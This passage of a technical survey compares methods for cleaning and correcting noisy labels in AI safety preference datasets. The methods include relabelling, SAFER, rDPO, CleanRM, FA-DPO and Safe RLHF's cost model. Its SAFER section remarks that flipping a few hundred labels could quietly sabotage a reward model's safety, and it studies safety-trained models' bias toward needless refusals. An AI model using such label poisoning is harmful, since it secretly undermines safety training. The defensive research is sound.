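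Committees of reward models generally beat a single GPT-4o judge. Yeh and Li suggest this is because a single judge, forced to choose between two harmful responses, keeps about half of such pairs by chance, while a committee drops more of them. But if the six reward models chose randomly and independently, a majority would reject the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would drop fewer of these pairs than the single judge. The advantage must come from something else, such as better judgement on other pairs.

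A committee is also less useful when its members make the same mistakes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, the leaderboard that supplied both committees, shared a base model or had very similar training data. They relabelled pairs by having people carefully check a small set and language models label many more, with similar human-checked pairs as examples. The process focused on pairs resembling those the current reward model got wrong. A later automatic stage brought the total to 26 million training pairs from a pool of 40 million. The resulting 8B reward model beat all earlier open models on seven benchmarks, though these covered much more than safety.

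For new datasets, Yeh and colleagues recommend adding a "both are bad" option. They also suggest asking annotators to recheck any label that the whole committee rejects and assigning extra annotators where the committee is split. Using the committee to direct human effort is safer than letting it overwrite labels.

### Cleaning HH-RLHF with GPT-4

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, produced another cleaned version of HH-RLHF, called CHH-RLHF. They asked GPT-4 four times which response in each pair was better, with the option of saying that both were toxic or harmful. From 76,256 training pairs they removed 3,604 (4.7%):

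- 2,368 on which GPT-4 split two against two
- 634 they classed as toxic
- 548 with two identical responses
- 54 with an empty response

A much larger group of 20,938 pairs (27%) stayed in the dataset. For each of these, GPT-4's choice differed from the original label at least three times out of four. Liu, Yi and colleagues call these pairs reliable, but don't make clear whether they reversed the labels. If they did, they made CHH-RLHF mainly by relabelling, since they reversed almost six times as many pairs as they removed.

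The low removal rate also doesn't apply to red-teaming data. They classed 39% of pairs in the harmlessness test set as toxic, compared with 0.8% of the training pairs, which suggests that few of the training pairs came from red-teaming. The 39% is close to the result of Chehbouni and colleagues, who read red-teaming conversations and found that 43.7% of the chosen responses were harmful.

Liu, Yi and colleagues used the cleaned test sets to measure existing reward models. On the harmlessness set, accuracy ranged from 45.3% for GPT-J, which is worse than guessing, to 77.3% for Starling-34B. They didn't retrain any reward models on the cleaned data, so their results don't show whether training on it produces better ones.

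They trained language models on both versions with DPO and used Starling-34B to score the responses. On harmlessness prompts, cleaning raised the average score from −10.3 to −9.5 for Pythia-2.8B and from −9.7 to −8.9 for LLaMA-7B. On helpfulness prompts, the gains were smaller, at 0.3 and 0.4. These effects were fairly modest compared with a separate experiment on Alpaca-7B, in which replacing the worst of four reward models with the best raised the harmlessness score by 1.8.

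### Safer models with the same trade-off

If safety rises after cleaning, the model may have learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, or it may just refuse more often. To distinguish these explanations, Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, trained models at many settings and measured safety and helpfulness separately. They trained a version of Alpaca-7B for helpfulness with DPO and then for safety on PKU-SafeRLHF, varying the constraint strength and the number of training steps in the safety stage.

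They also compared the full dataset with a cleaned one. They used MD-Judge, a safety classifier, to estimate the probability that each response was safe, and removed pairs in which the rejected response scored more than 0.25 above the chosen one. This removed 577 of 26,872 pairs, about 2%.

At the same training settings, removing those 577 pairs made the models significantly safer on adult content, the category where earlier models had been weakest. But it didn't necessarily improve the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Models trained with and without the pairs typically lay on the same Pareto front, the set of combinations where neither quality can be improved without reducing the other. A developer could have achieved much the same result by keeping the pairs and lowering the constraint strength.

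Tran and colleagues blame a bias that safety training creates regardless of the prompt. They gave models 500 prompts made of random tokens and compared the logits, the raw scores for each possible next token, before and after safety training. Logits rose much more for tokens that begin negative or dismissive replies than for other tokens. The bias grew as the constraint strength fell. A model with this bias also refuses harmless requests more often, so cleaner labels alone won't fix the problem.

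Tran and colleagues removed nearly 2,000 examples whose responses opened with negative phrases, but a similar bias remained. They conclude that the bias comes from safety alignment itself rather than from the refusals in the dataset, and suggest that the model overfits because the dataset covers few topics.

They tested the explanation by correcting the bias. For each of the first 20 positions in a response, they averaged the change in logits over the random prompts and subtracted that average during generation. This raised one model's helpfulness win rate against the starting model from 0.59 to 0.67, while safety stayed high. The correction worked for models trained on either dataset, which is good evidence that the bias causes part of the lost helpfulness. Some responses remained unhelpful without their negative openings, so the bias doesn't cause all of the loss.

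The result is strong evidence that safety alone is not enough to judge a cleaning method. It is weaker evidence against cleaning in general, because the filter removed only pairs whose labels clearly favoured the less safe response and kept pairs with two equally harmful responses. Liu, Yi and colleagues found gains on both harmlessness and helpfulness prompts, but they may have reversed more than a quarter of the labels, and they didn't compare models across a range of training settings.

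### Finding the most influential pairs

If a few hundred pairs can change a model's safety, finding them matters more than estimating the overall error rate. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for such pairs by examining the internals of a reward model. They first trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from the safety datasets PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix.

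They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Theirs had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. Many such features correspond to a recognisable idea. One of theirs became active on text that promoted harmful, explicit or discriminatory material.

To find features related to safety, Shi and colleagues compared the total activity of each feature i in chosen responses (h⁺) and rejected ones (h⁻):

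sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

The constant C stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the highest-ranking features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating. They treated features with positive s as safe and those with negative s as unsafe. A response's safety score is its safe-feature activity minus its unsafe-feature activity, divided by its length. A pair's score is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.

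They dropped the lowest-scoring pairs or reversed the highest-scoring ones, and trained new reward models on the result. The table gives the percentage of RewardBench test pairs that each model ranked correctly:

| Change to the training data | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Drop lowest-scoring 4% | 94.2 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
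| Drop random 4% | 93.0 | 91.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| Reverse highest-scoring 0.5% | 83.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| Reverse highest-scoring 5% | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| Reverse random 5% | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |

Dropping the worst 4% of pairs improved safety by less than two points. The gain is probably real, since SAFER beat random removal at every level from 2% to 10%, but random changes moved some scores by about a point. Reversing the labels on the best 0.5%, or roughly 500 pairs, lowered safety by eight or nine points. An automatic filter would rarely reverse such clear pairs by mistake, but the damage shows why reversing a label needs much stronger evidence than dropping a pair. It also shows that someone who can alter a few hundred labels could sabotage a reward model's safety without affecting its chat score.

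SAFER relies partly on the labels it is meant to check. It identifies safe features from the responses labelled as preferred, and GPT-4o rates only whether a feature is relevant to safety. If one kind of harmful response were consistently labelled as preferred, the matching feature would count as safe, and the method would keep the pairs that teach that harm. Shi and colleagues tested only reward models, so the effect on a language model trained with those reward models is unknown.

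Influence functions can also find important pairs by estimating how much each training example affects a model's performance on selected test cases. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that they can detect complex labeller biases in preference data. Because the test cases can come from a carefully checked set, this approach can avoid some of SAFER's circularity.

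### What filtering costs

Strict filters can discard most of a dataset. Kumar and colleagues, for example, kept only 11.8% of their pairs. Milder filters can still change the mix of topics. Source-Aware Cleaning drops 31% of the harmlessness pairs and none of the helpfulness pairs, which cuts the harmlessness share of the dataset from about 27% to 20%.

Filtering often removes the difficult pairs. Reward models are most likely to disagree about borderline requests, such as a question about drug doses that could come from a nurse or from someone planning self-harm. If a filter removes those pairs, the model learns mostly from obvious cases and gets little guidance on which borderline requests to answer. Shi and colleagues suspect this is why removing more than 4% of the data brought no further gain.

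Researchers disagree about whether difficult pairs are worth keeping. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) defined a pair as difficult if a model trained on other pairs from the same dataset had a high loss on it. Training on difficult pairs made four models worse. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help, so mislabelling was probably not the main problem. Larger models could use more of the difficult data. The best share of the dataset to train on was 64% for a 3B model and 81% for a 14B model. A filter tuned on a small model may therefore discard pairs that a larger one could learn from.

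*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends nearly the opposite, keeping the pairs whose responses an already trained model distinguishes least clearly. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also argues for keeping difficult pairs and changing how the model trains on them. Gao and colleagues used general chat data, so their results may not apply to safety, where a rare borderline case may matter more than the average quality of a response.

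The variety of prompts may matter more than the number of pairs. One method that Yeh and Li tested selects about 6,000 prompts to cover different subjects, without using the labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF it scored 7.17, second only to the majority-vote filter, while training on the full set of about 73,000 pairs scored 6.32.

Filtering can also leave harmful responses in the data if the judge's policy doesn't cover them. The judge that Kumar and colleagues used covered fewer kinds of harm than PKU-SafeRLHF's policy. A response that helps someone infringe copyright, for example, is unsafe under that policy but could pass the filter and become a chosen response. Random labelling errors partly cancel out over many pairs, but a gap in the judge's policy teaches the model the same mistake each time. Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning can remove minority viewpoints in the same way.

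Developers can catch some of this by counting the pairs that survive in each topic and having people read random samples of the kept and dropped pairs. Counts and label checks won't predict every weakness, however. Tran and colleagues found that adult content had about as many pairs as other categories and no unusual number of bad labels, yet earlier safety-trained models still did worst on it.

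## Correcting the training loss for flipped labels

Instead of deciding which pairs to drop or relabel, developers can keep every pair as recorded and change the loss so that the effects of flipped labels cancel on average. To do this, they need to know how often the labels are wrong, but they don't need to identify the wrong ones.

### Two losses with a single flip rate

Let m be the margin on a pair, which is the implicit reward of the response recorded as chosen minus that of the one recorded as rejected. DPO's loss for the pair is ℓ(m) = −log σ(m). Reversing the label changes the sign of the margin, so the loss becomes ℓ(−m). In the simplest noise model, each label is flipped independently with the same probability ε.

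Eric Mitchell, one of the researchers behind DPO, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. It replaces the hard label with a soft one that counts the recorded choice as right with probability 1 − ε:

L_cDPO = (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m)

For any single pair, this loss is lowest when the margin m satisfies σ(m) = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, training stops widening the margin at about 1.39, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening it. This limits the damage from a wrong label, but it also reduces how much the model learns from a correct one.

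Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) introduced in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

L_rDPO = [(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

This loss is unbiased, which means that its average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. To prove it, let m be the margin under the correct label. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise ℓ(m) and ℓ(−m) trade places. The average is

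{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] + ε[(1 − ε)ℓ(−m) − εℓ(m)]} / (1 − 2ε)

The ℓ(−m) terms cancel, leaving ℓ(m) multiplied by [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε). Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, this factor equals 1.

Take ε = 0.2, which is close to the share of inverted labels that Kumar and colleagues' audit implies for HH-RLHF pairs with exactly one safe response. With a margin of 1, ℓ(1) is 0.313 and ℓ(−1) is 1.313. The three losses are then:

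| Loss | Correct label (80%) | Flipped label (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.513 |
| cDPO | 0.513 | 1.113 | 0.633 |
| rDPO | −0.020 | 1.647 | 0.313 |

Only rDPO recovers the clean-label loss of 0.313. cDPO ends up further from it than ordinary DPO because it adds simulated noise to labels that are already noisy. If one response is always better and 80% of the recorded labels agree, the margin settles at 1.39 under DPO and 0.75 under cDPO. With clean labels, it would grow without limit.

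The gradients differ in the same way. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares how strongly each method pushes the two responses apart. DPO weights each pair by 1 − σ(m). cDPO subtracts ε from this weight, and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε), which is one third when ε = 0.2.

The weight in rDPO therefore never falls to zero. Training keeps widening the gap on every pair, including the flipped ones, and the loss has no lower bound. While the model is still learning patterns shared by many pairs, the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones. After many passes over the data, a large model could memorise every recorded label, right or wrong. The proof of unbiasedness doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a fixed model, not one already fitted to those labels.

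Results on safety data agree with this account. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, trained Llama-3-8B on a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF without adding any flipped labels. The classifier MD-Judge rated 26.6% of the DPO model's responses unsafe, compared with 37.9% for cDPO and 6.6% for rDPO. rDPO's result can't be credited entirely to repaired labels, because its extra push moves the model further from the reference policy whatever the labels contain. A lower β might have had a similar effect.

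### Variance and wrong estimates

rDPO pays for its correct average with more variance. The corrected losses on a correct and a flipped label differ by m/(1 − 2ε), so random flips give the loss on a pair a variance of

ε(1 − ε)m² / (1 − 2ε)²

For a margin of 1, the variance of the corrected loss is 0.44 at a flip rate of ε = 0.2, 6.0 at ε = 0.4 and 24.8 at ε = 0.45. Estimating the average loss with the same precision therefore takes about 14 times as many pairs at ε = 0.4 as at ε = 0.2, and 56 times as many at ε = 0.45. At ε = 0.5 the labels are random and the formula divides by zero.

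Developers also have to estimate ε, and the estimate may be wrong. If they use ε̂ when the true rate is ε, the average corrected loss becomes

(1 − s)ℓ(m) + sℓ(−m), where s = (ε − ε̂)/(1 − 2ε̂)

The quantity s is the flip rate left over after the correction. If the true rate is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.1, s is 0.125, so the correction removes a little over a third of the noise.

If the estimate is 0.3, s is −0.25. A negative flip rate means that the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident, even where people honestly disagree. In the earlier example, competent annotators split 70–30, which gives DPO a margin of 0.85. Assuming a flip rate of 0.2 raises the margin to 1.61, and assuming 0.3 pushes the model towards certainty. It is therefore usually safer for the estimate to be slightly too low, which leaves some noise in the data but doesn't train the model to treat disagreement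 as consensus.

### Why one flip rate suits safety data badly

Annotators rarely misjudge an explicit bomb recipe, but they make more mistakes and disagree more on questions about medication doses or security testing. A loss correction that uses a single flip rate averages over both kinds of prompt, so it corrects neither properly.

Suppose 90% of pairs are clear, with a flip rate of 2%, and 10% are borderline, with a flip rate of 40%. The overall rate is 5.8%, and most of the flipped labels are in the borderline pairs. Correcting every pair with the overall rate lowers the effective flip rate of the borderline pairs only to 38.7%. It lowers the rate for the clear pairs to −4.3%, which makes the model slightly overconfident about them.

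The direction of an error also matters. Let μ be the probability that a safe response is labeled "harmful", and ν the probability that a harmful response is labeled "safe". If Llama Guard had supplied the labels, μ would be 5.5% and ν would be 41%, based on Ji and colleagues' test. On a dataset that is half safe and half harmful, the average error rate is about 23%. Correcting every label with that average still leaves a flip rate of 33% on the harmful responses and overcorrects the safe ones by the same amount.

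Unequal error rates can even reverse the majority label. If a type of response is harmful 60% of the time, Llama Guard's error rates would lead to 62% of these responses being labeled "safe" (0.4 × 0.945 + 0.6 × 0.41), so a model trained on the labels would learn that the type is usually safe. Equal error rates below one half bring the proportions closer to 50–50 but keep the majority label correct.

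### Estimating two error rates for each response

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates both rates separately for every example. It trains a reward model on single responses, each labeled 1 (good) or 0 (bad). For safety, 1 can stand for "safe", which keeps the meanings of μ and ν given above. Noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to recover the rates, so the method also needs a set of examples with clean labels.

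1. A language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A small network reads the embedding and predicts μ and ν for that response.
2. The method uses these rates to estimate the true label from the recorded label r, as (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν).
3. It compares the estimated labels with those in the clean set and adjusts the small network until the two agree for similar responses.
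4. It trains the reward model on all the noisy examples, with a loss corrected for each example's own rates.

The formula in step 2 is the prevalence correction from the audit, applied to each response. With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, a recorded 1 becomes about 1.17 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.5. Although neither value is a possible label, their average, weighted by how often each is recorded, equals the true label. This average is 0.9 × 1.17 + 0.1 × (−0.5) ≈ 1 for a truly safe response and 0.3 × 1.17 + 0.7 × (−0.5) ≈ 0 for a truly harmful one.

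Step 3 uses optimal transport, which measures how far apart two collections are by finding the smallest total change that turns one into the other. Here the collections are the noisy examples, with their estimated labels, and the clean examples. Matching a noisy example to a clean one counts as a larger change if their embeddings are far apart or their labels disagree. Training adjusts the predicted values of μ and ν to minimize the total change.

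Pan and colleagues match labels and content together because matching only the overall share of safe labels could pair a noisy answer about drugs with a clean one about tax, even when the total is right.

The corrected losses in step 4 depend on the recorded label. Writing ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ for the ordinary losses under labels 1 and 0, they are

recorded 1: [(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

recorded 0: [(1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁] / (1 − μ − ν)

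Setting μ = ν = ε gives the same form as rDPO, and the proof is similar. For a truly safe response, weighting the first line by 1 − μ and the second by μ cancels the ℓ₀ terms and leaves ℓ₁.

This guarantee holds only if the loss uses the true error rates and μ + ν < 1. Pan and colleagues also prove that the estimated rates approach the true ones, but only if the estimated labels come to match the true ones and each neighbourhood of similar responses has both good and bad examples. A clean set with no examples of some rare kind of harm would break that condition, and the method would have to estimate the error rates from unrelated responses.

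### How well CleanRM worked

Pan and colleagues tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF and two general datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. They converted each dataset's existing scores, which for PKU-SafeRLHF rate the severity of harm, into yes-or-no labels and treated these as correct. They set aside 5% of the training data as the clean set and flipped labels in the rest. For HelpSteer, which has about 37,000 responses, 5% is roughly 1,800 checked labels.

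Each label's flip probability depended on the prediction of an ordinary reward model trained on the clean labels. This is more realistic than flipping at random, but it also suits CleanRM, because the errors follow a pattern that a network with similar embeddings as input can learn. Human mistakes may be less regular. The supposedly clean labels also contain errors, as the quality checks on PKU-SafeRLHF showed.

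The main measure was R², the share of variation in the true labels that the reward model's scores explain. On PKU-SafeRLHF it was 0.652 for ordinary training, 0.771 for the best of 20 rival methods, and 0.803 for CleanRM. Replacing CleanRM's separate rates with one overall rate cut its R² to 0.689, about a quarter of the full method's gain over ordinary training. This supports using separate rates rather than a single one, though the experimenters had added noise to the data that varies by example.

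The clean set could be smaller than 5% of the training data. On UltraFeedback, the gains levelled off at about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the training data. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² stayed above 0.80 with one fifth of the clean set and a 20% flip rate. However, none of the rival methods trains a reward model on the clean set alone, so the results don't show how much the noisy 95% contributes.

Pan and colleagues then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to fine-tune two language models with reinforcement learning. They tested them on HarmBench, FFT and DAN, three collections of adversarial prompts. The table shows the share of responses that another model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, judged safe:

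| Reward model | Qwen3-8B: HarmBench | FFT | DAN | LLaMA3.1-8B: HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.5% | 28.7% | 59.5% | 52.2% | 39.9% | 46.3% |
| Best rival | 74.9% | 44.3% | 67.8% | 66.7% | 55.9% | 54.0% |
| CleanRM | 79.4% | 51.5% | 75.0% | 69.6% | 58.2% | 57.5% |

The gains over uncorrected training are large in both models, at 11 to 23 percentage points, but the best models still gave unsafe answers to between a fifth and a half of the prompts. The judge counted every refusal as safe, and the models weren't tested on harmless requests, so the results can't rule out the general bias towards refusal that Tran and colleagues found.

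CleanRM doesn't apply directly to preference pairs, because its labels describe single responses. Pan and colleagues leave the extension to pairs for future work. PKU-SafeRLHF has suitable safety labels, but someone would have to collect them for HH-RLHF.

### Learning which pairs look flipped

Xu and colleagues work directly with pairs and don't use a clean set. Their method, FA-DPO, gives each pair its own flip rate ε, which a simple logistic model predicts from six features. These are the average and the difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. They reason that people make more mistakes on long or confusing text and on responses that are hard to tell apart.

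If p = σ(m) is the model's probability for the recorded preference before any flip, the probability of seeing that label after possible flips is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). FA-DPO minimises the negative logarithm of this probability. Training first warms up the flip model, then alternates between updating it and updating the language model.

Ordinary DPO gives flipped pairs more and more influence as the model learns, and the resulting weights avoid this. When the model strongly disagrees with a label (p = 0.1) and ε = 0.2, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.9, while FA-DPO gives it 0.21. If the estimated flip rate passes 0.5, the gradient changes sign and training favours the response recorded as rejected.

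However, discounting surprising labels is risky for safety, because a correct label on an unusual kind of harm can look just like a flipped one. Xu and colleagues prove that the flip model converges quickly, but they assume that the language model already predicts the true preferences, which is what the training is supposed to achieve.

They tested FA-DPO on Pythia-1B by flipping labels according to another logistic model of the same features. The table gives the percentage of clean test pairs that each method ranked correctly on HH_Golden, a dataset with large differences between chosen and rejected responses:

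| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 98.9 | 83.5 | 58.6 |
| cDPO | 99.2 | 82.5 | 60.9 |
| rDPO | 96.8 | 87.8 | 56.8 |
| FA-DPO | 99.6 | 98.1 | 98.8 |

FA-DPO's near-perfect score with 40% of labels flipped probably depends heavily on how the experiment chose which labels to flip. Xu and colleagues reversed only pairs whose predicted flip probability exceeded 0.8, so the flips followed the kind of rule FA-DPO can learn. They did make the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features. The experiment shows that errors that follow a rule can be corrected without clean labels, but real annotators' errors may be less predictable.

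Meta-reweighting uses a second network to learn how much weight each pair should have, and it needs no explicit flip rate. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) show that suitable weights can cancel the effect of flips exactly. Suppose the true preference for a response is 90% and the flip rate is 20%. The recorded preference is then 74%, which lowers the odds from 9 to 2.85. Giving labels that favour the response 3.16 times the weight of the opposite labels restores the odds to 9.

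Nobody knows these weights in advance. The proof assumes that a clean set guides the second network, but the practical method, PACMR-DPO, uses a consistency test instead. It translates each prompt from English to Chinese and back, and adjusts the weights so that the model prefers the same response for both versions. The proof doesn't cover this test, and a model that prefers a harmful answer however the user phrases the question would pass it.

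Qu and colleagues flipped labels at random and used GPT-5.1 to judge each method's answers against those of ordinary DPO. On the HH dialogue data, PACMR-DPO won 65% of comparisons with 20% of labels flipped, 74% with 30% flipped and 41% with 40% flipped. rDPO won 45%, 50% and 41% at the same flip rates. cDPO won only 13% to 19% and lost more often than it won at every flip rate, which fits the calculation that it weakens an already weak signal.

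At the highest flip rate, PACMR-DPO barely distinguished correct labels from flipped ones. Its average weight was 0.52 for correct pairs and 0.50 for flipped pairs, compared with 0.54 and 0.39 at the lowest rate. A version guided by clean labels won 39% of comparisons at the highest rate, so adding clean labels didn't solve the problem either.

### Making safety training less sensitive

Yang and colleagues' method, ShaPO, looks for a solution where small changes to the model's parameters do little harm to the training objective, and it doesn't model the flips. The idea is that noisy labels cause erratic updates, which matter less if the loss is fairly flat around the solution.

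ShaPO shifts only the parameters most relevant to safety. To find them, it trains a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, and selects the 1% of neurons most closely aligned with the probe. At regular intervals during training, it shifts those neurons' parameters in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original model.

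The correction has a token-level version, which works with DPO or a similar loss, and a reward-level version, which replaces the recorded labels with preferences from an existing reward model.

Yang and colleagues flipped between 0% and 40% of the training labels for Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B and tested the models on clean data. They report that both versions kept higher win rates than the rival methods as noise increased, and that the reward-level version did best at every flip rate. But that version's reward model had already learned from the same dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, before anyone flipped the labels. The experiment therefore shows the value of a reliable second source of labels more than it shows resistance to noise.

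In an ablation on Llama-3-8B without added label flips, adding the reward model to DPO cut the share of unsafe responses from 26.6% to 18.4%, and adding ShaPO's parameter shifts cut it further to 16.3%. Most of the improvement came from the reward model. When Yang and colleagues started from Dr.DPO, a stronger method, the reward model cut the share from 4.4% to 3.4% and the parameter shifts cut it to 1.1%, so the shifts contributed more. These tests again measured unsafe answers but not needless refusals.

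Ji and Wan's *TLRS-DPO* (2026) also leaves the labels unchanged. It penalizes individual tokens in rejected responses when their probability has risen unusually far above their probability under the reference policy. Its performance fell by 2.9% when 20% of labels were randomly flipped. The penalty still depends on the recorded label to identify the rejected response, so a flipped label can make it penalize tokens in a good answer.

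The methods differ most in what developers have to know or supply before training:

| Method | What it needs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO and rDPO | One flip rate | Every label is equally likely to be wrong |
| CleanRM | A clean set | Similar responses have similar error rates, and the clean set covers them |
| FA-DPO | Features that predict mistakes | Surprising labels with those features are usually wrong |
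| PACMR-DPO | A way to rephrase prompts | Consistent preferences are usually correct |
| ShaPO, token level | Safety labels for the probe | A few parameters control most safety behaviour |
| ShaPO, reward level | Safety labels and a reward model | The reward model doesn't share the dataset's errors |

A team that can obtain a set of clean labels has the strongest reason to use it to estimate per-example flip rates, because it can also check the estimates against held-out clean labels. When there is no clean set, FA-DPO and PACMR-DPO use the model itself to decide which labels to trust.

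### When ordinary training survives the noise

Some datasets may not need a correction. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied DPO and two related losses without any adjustment for flips. They proved that the trained model can still rank nearly all new pairs correctly if the flip rate stays far enough below one half. The condition on the flip rate is

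ε ≤ 1/2 − C · [(2 + γ)/γ] · √(log N / N)

Here N is the number of training examples, C is a constant, and γ measures how tightly the embeddings cluster. If the condition holds and the clusters point in sufficiently different directions, then with high probability the share of new pairs ranked wrongly is at most a constant times exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))), where d is the embedding dimension.

Equal, random flips shrink the difference between two responses without changing which one most labels favour, so enough data can reveal the right order. The amount of data needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is about 2.8 times as much data as clean labels require at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. As the flip rate approaches one half, the error rises roughly linearly towards 50%.

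The proof assumes a simplified setting with two clusters of prompts, a single-token preferred response for each cluster, a limited number of training steps, and independent label flips. Im and Li expect the result to hold when flip rates vary by example, provided ε is set to their average. That would cover errors scattered across the data, but errors concentrated in borderline prompts could still shift the model's boundary there. The guarantee also concerns only how responses rank, and ranking the better response higher doesn't ensure that the model will write it.

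To test the theory, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on statements about two behaviours and flipped up to half of the labels. As they flipped more labels, accuracy fell sooner for "desire to remove safety precautions" than for "willingness to make acausal trades". The model's embeddings also separated the two sides of the first behaviour less clearly, with a distance of 5.1 between their averages, compared with 18.3 for the second. The distance for the first behaviour varied by model. It was 3.3 in a smaller Llama model and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned version of the 8B model.

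Developers can measure the distance between safe and unsafe examples before training. If it is large and the flip rate is modest, ordinary DPO may be good enough. If the examples overlap, as borderline safety cases often will, a correction is more likely to be worth the extra variance it adds. Im and Li didn't analyse the corrected losses, so their theory can't show how much a correction would help.

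### Labels that answer the wrong question

All the loss corrections assume that a correct label exists and that some process occasionally flipped it. In most safety data, such flips are only a small part of the problem.

In Kumar and colleagues' audit of PKU-SafeRLHF, only about 0.3% of pairs were inverted, while 81.9% had two unsafe responses. Setting ε to 0.003 changes almost nothing, and setting it to 0.819 would reverse the direction of training on every pair, including those that correctly favour a refusal. No value of ε helps when both responses are harmful, because correcting for label noise would only teach the model more precisely to prefer the less harmful one.

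The same applies to labels that record helpfulness. If an annotator correctly picked the more helpful reply, the clean label is the same as the recorded one, and rDPO would recover that preference even when that reply is less safe.

A clean set labelled for safety reveals the mismatch, but CleanRM may not be able to correct it. Zhu and colleagues split HH-RLHF's paired conversations into single ones, and their estimates for these give μ = 0.498 and ν = 0.502. The two sum to one, so the corrected loss divides by zero, as the prevalence correction did, and a better loss function can't recover information that the labels don't contain.

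## Giving safety its own label, apart from helpfulness

Correcting label noise cannot turn a judgement of helpfulness into one of safety, so the dataset needs both. Annotators compare the two responses for helpfulness and separately give each a safety label. The data can then show that both responses are unsafe, or that only the more helpful one is.

### A reward model and a cost model

The approach dates from 2023, when a team at Peking University released a training method called Safe RLHF. The team (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) had crowdworkers label each response as safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 categories of harm, then rank the responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

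The team trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. They trained a second network, the cost model C, on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. Let a be the more harmful response in a pair and b the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The cost model minimises

L_C = −E[log σ(C(x, a) − C(x, b))] − E[log σ(s_a · C(x, a)) + log σ(s_b · C(x, b))]

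The ranking term gives the more harmful response a higher cost. The safety-label term gives unsafe responses positive costs and safe ones negative costs, so zero separates the two. If two responses are both unsafe, costs of 3 and 1 therefore fit the labels better than costs of 1 and −1, although the gap is the same.

Comparisons alone can't supply that boundary. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, make the same point about a fixed limit on average reward. When Dai and colleagues trained a model on the harmlessness rankings alone, it predicted only 55.4% of safety labels correctly, compared with 95.6% for the full cost model. Safety labels also seemed to improve ranking accuracy, which rose from 69.5% to 74.5%.

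Ideally, the trained policy would earn as much reward as possible while every response it could give had a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible response, so Dai and colleagues constrained the average:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

A larger d requires a lower average cost. Training used d = 0 in the first round and d = 3 in the next two.

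A Lagrange multiplier, λ, turns the constraint into a penalty. Training maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] + d) and adjusts λ along the way:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (E[C] + d)

Here α is a learning rate. The multiplier λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it. With λ = 1, α = 0.01 and an average cost 5 points above the limit, one update raises λ to about 1.05. The policy update gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), so at λ = 3, cost has three quarters of the weight. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Extreme weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive multiplier.

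After three rounds of training Alpaca-7B, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. Separate labels don't account for all of the improvement, because each round also used new responses, and the last two added prompts from successful attacks on the current model.

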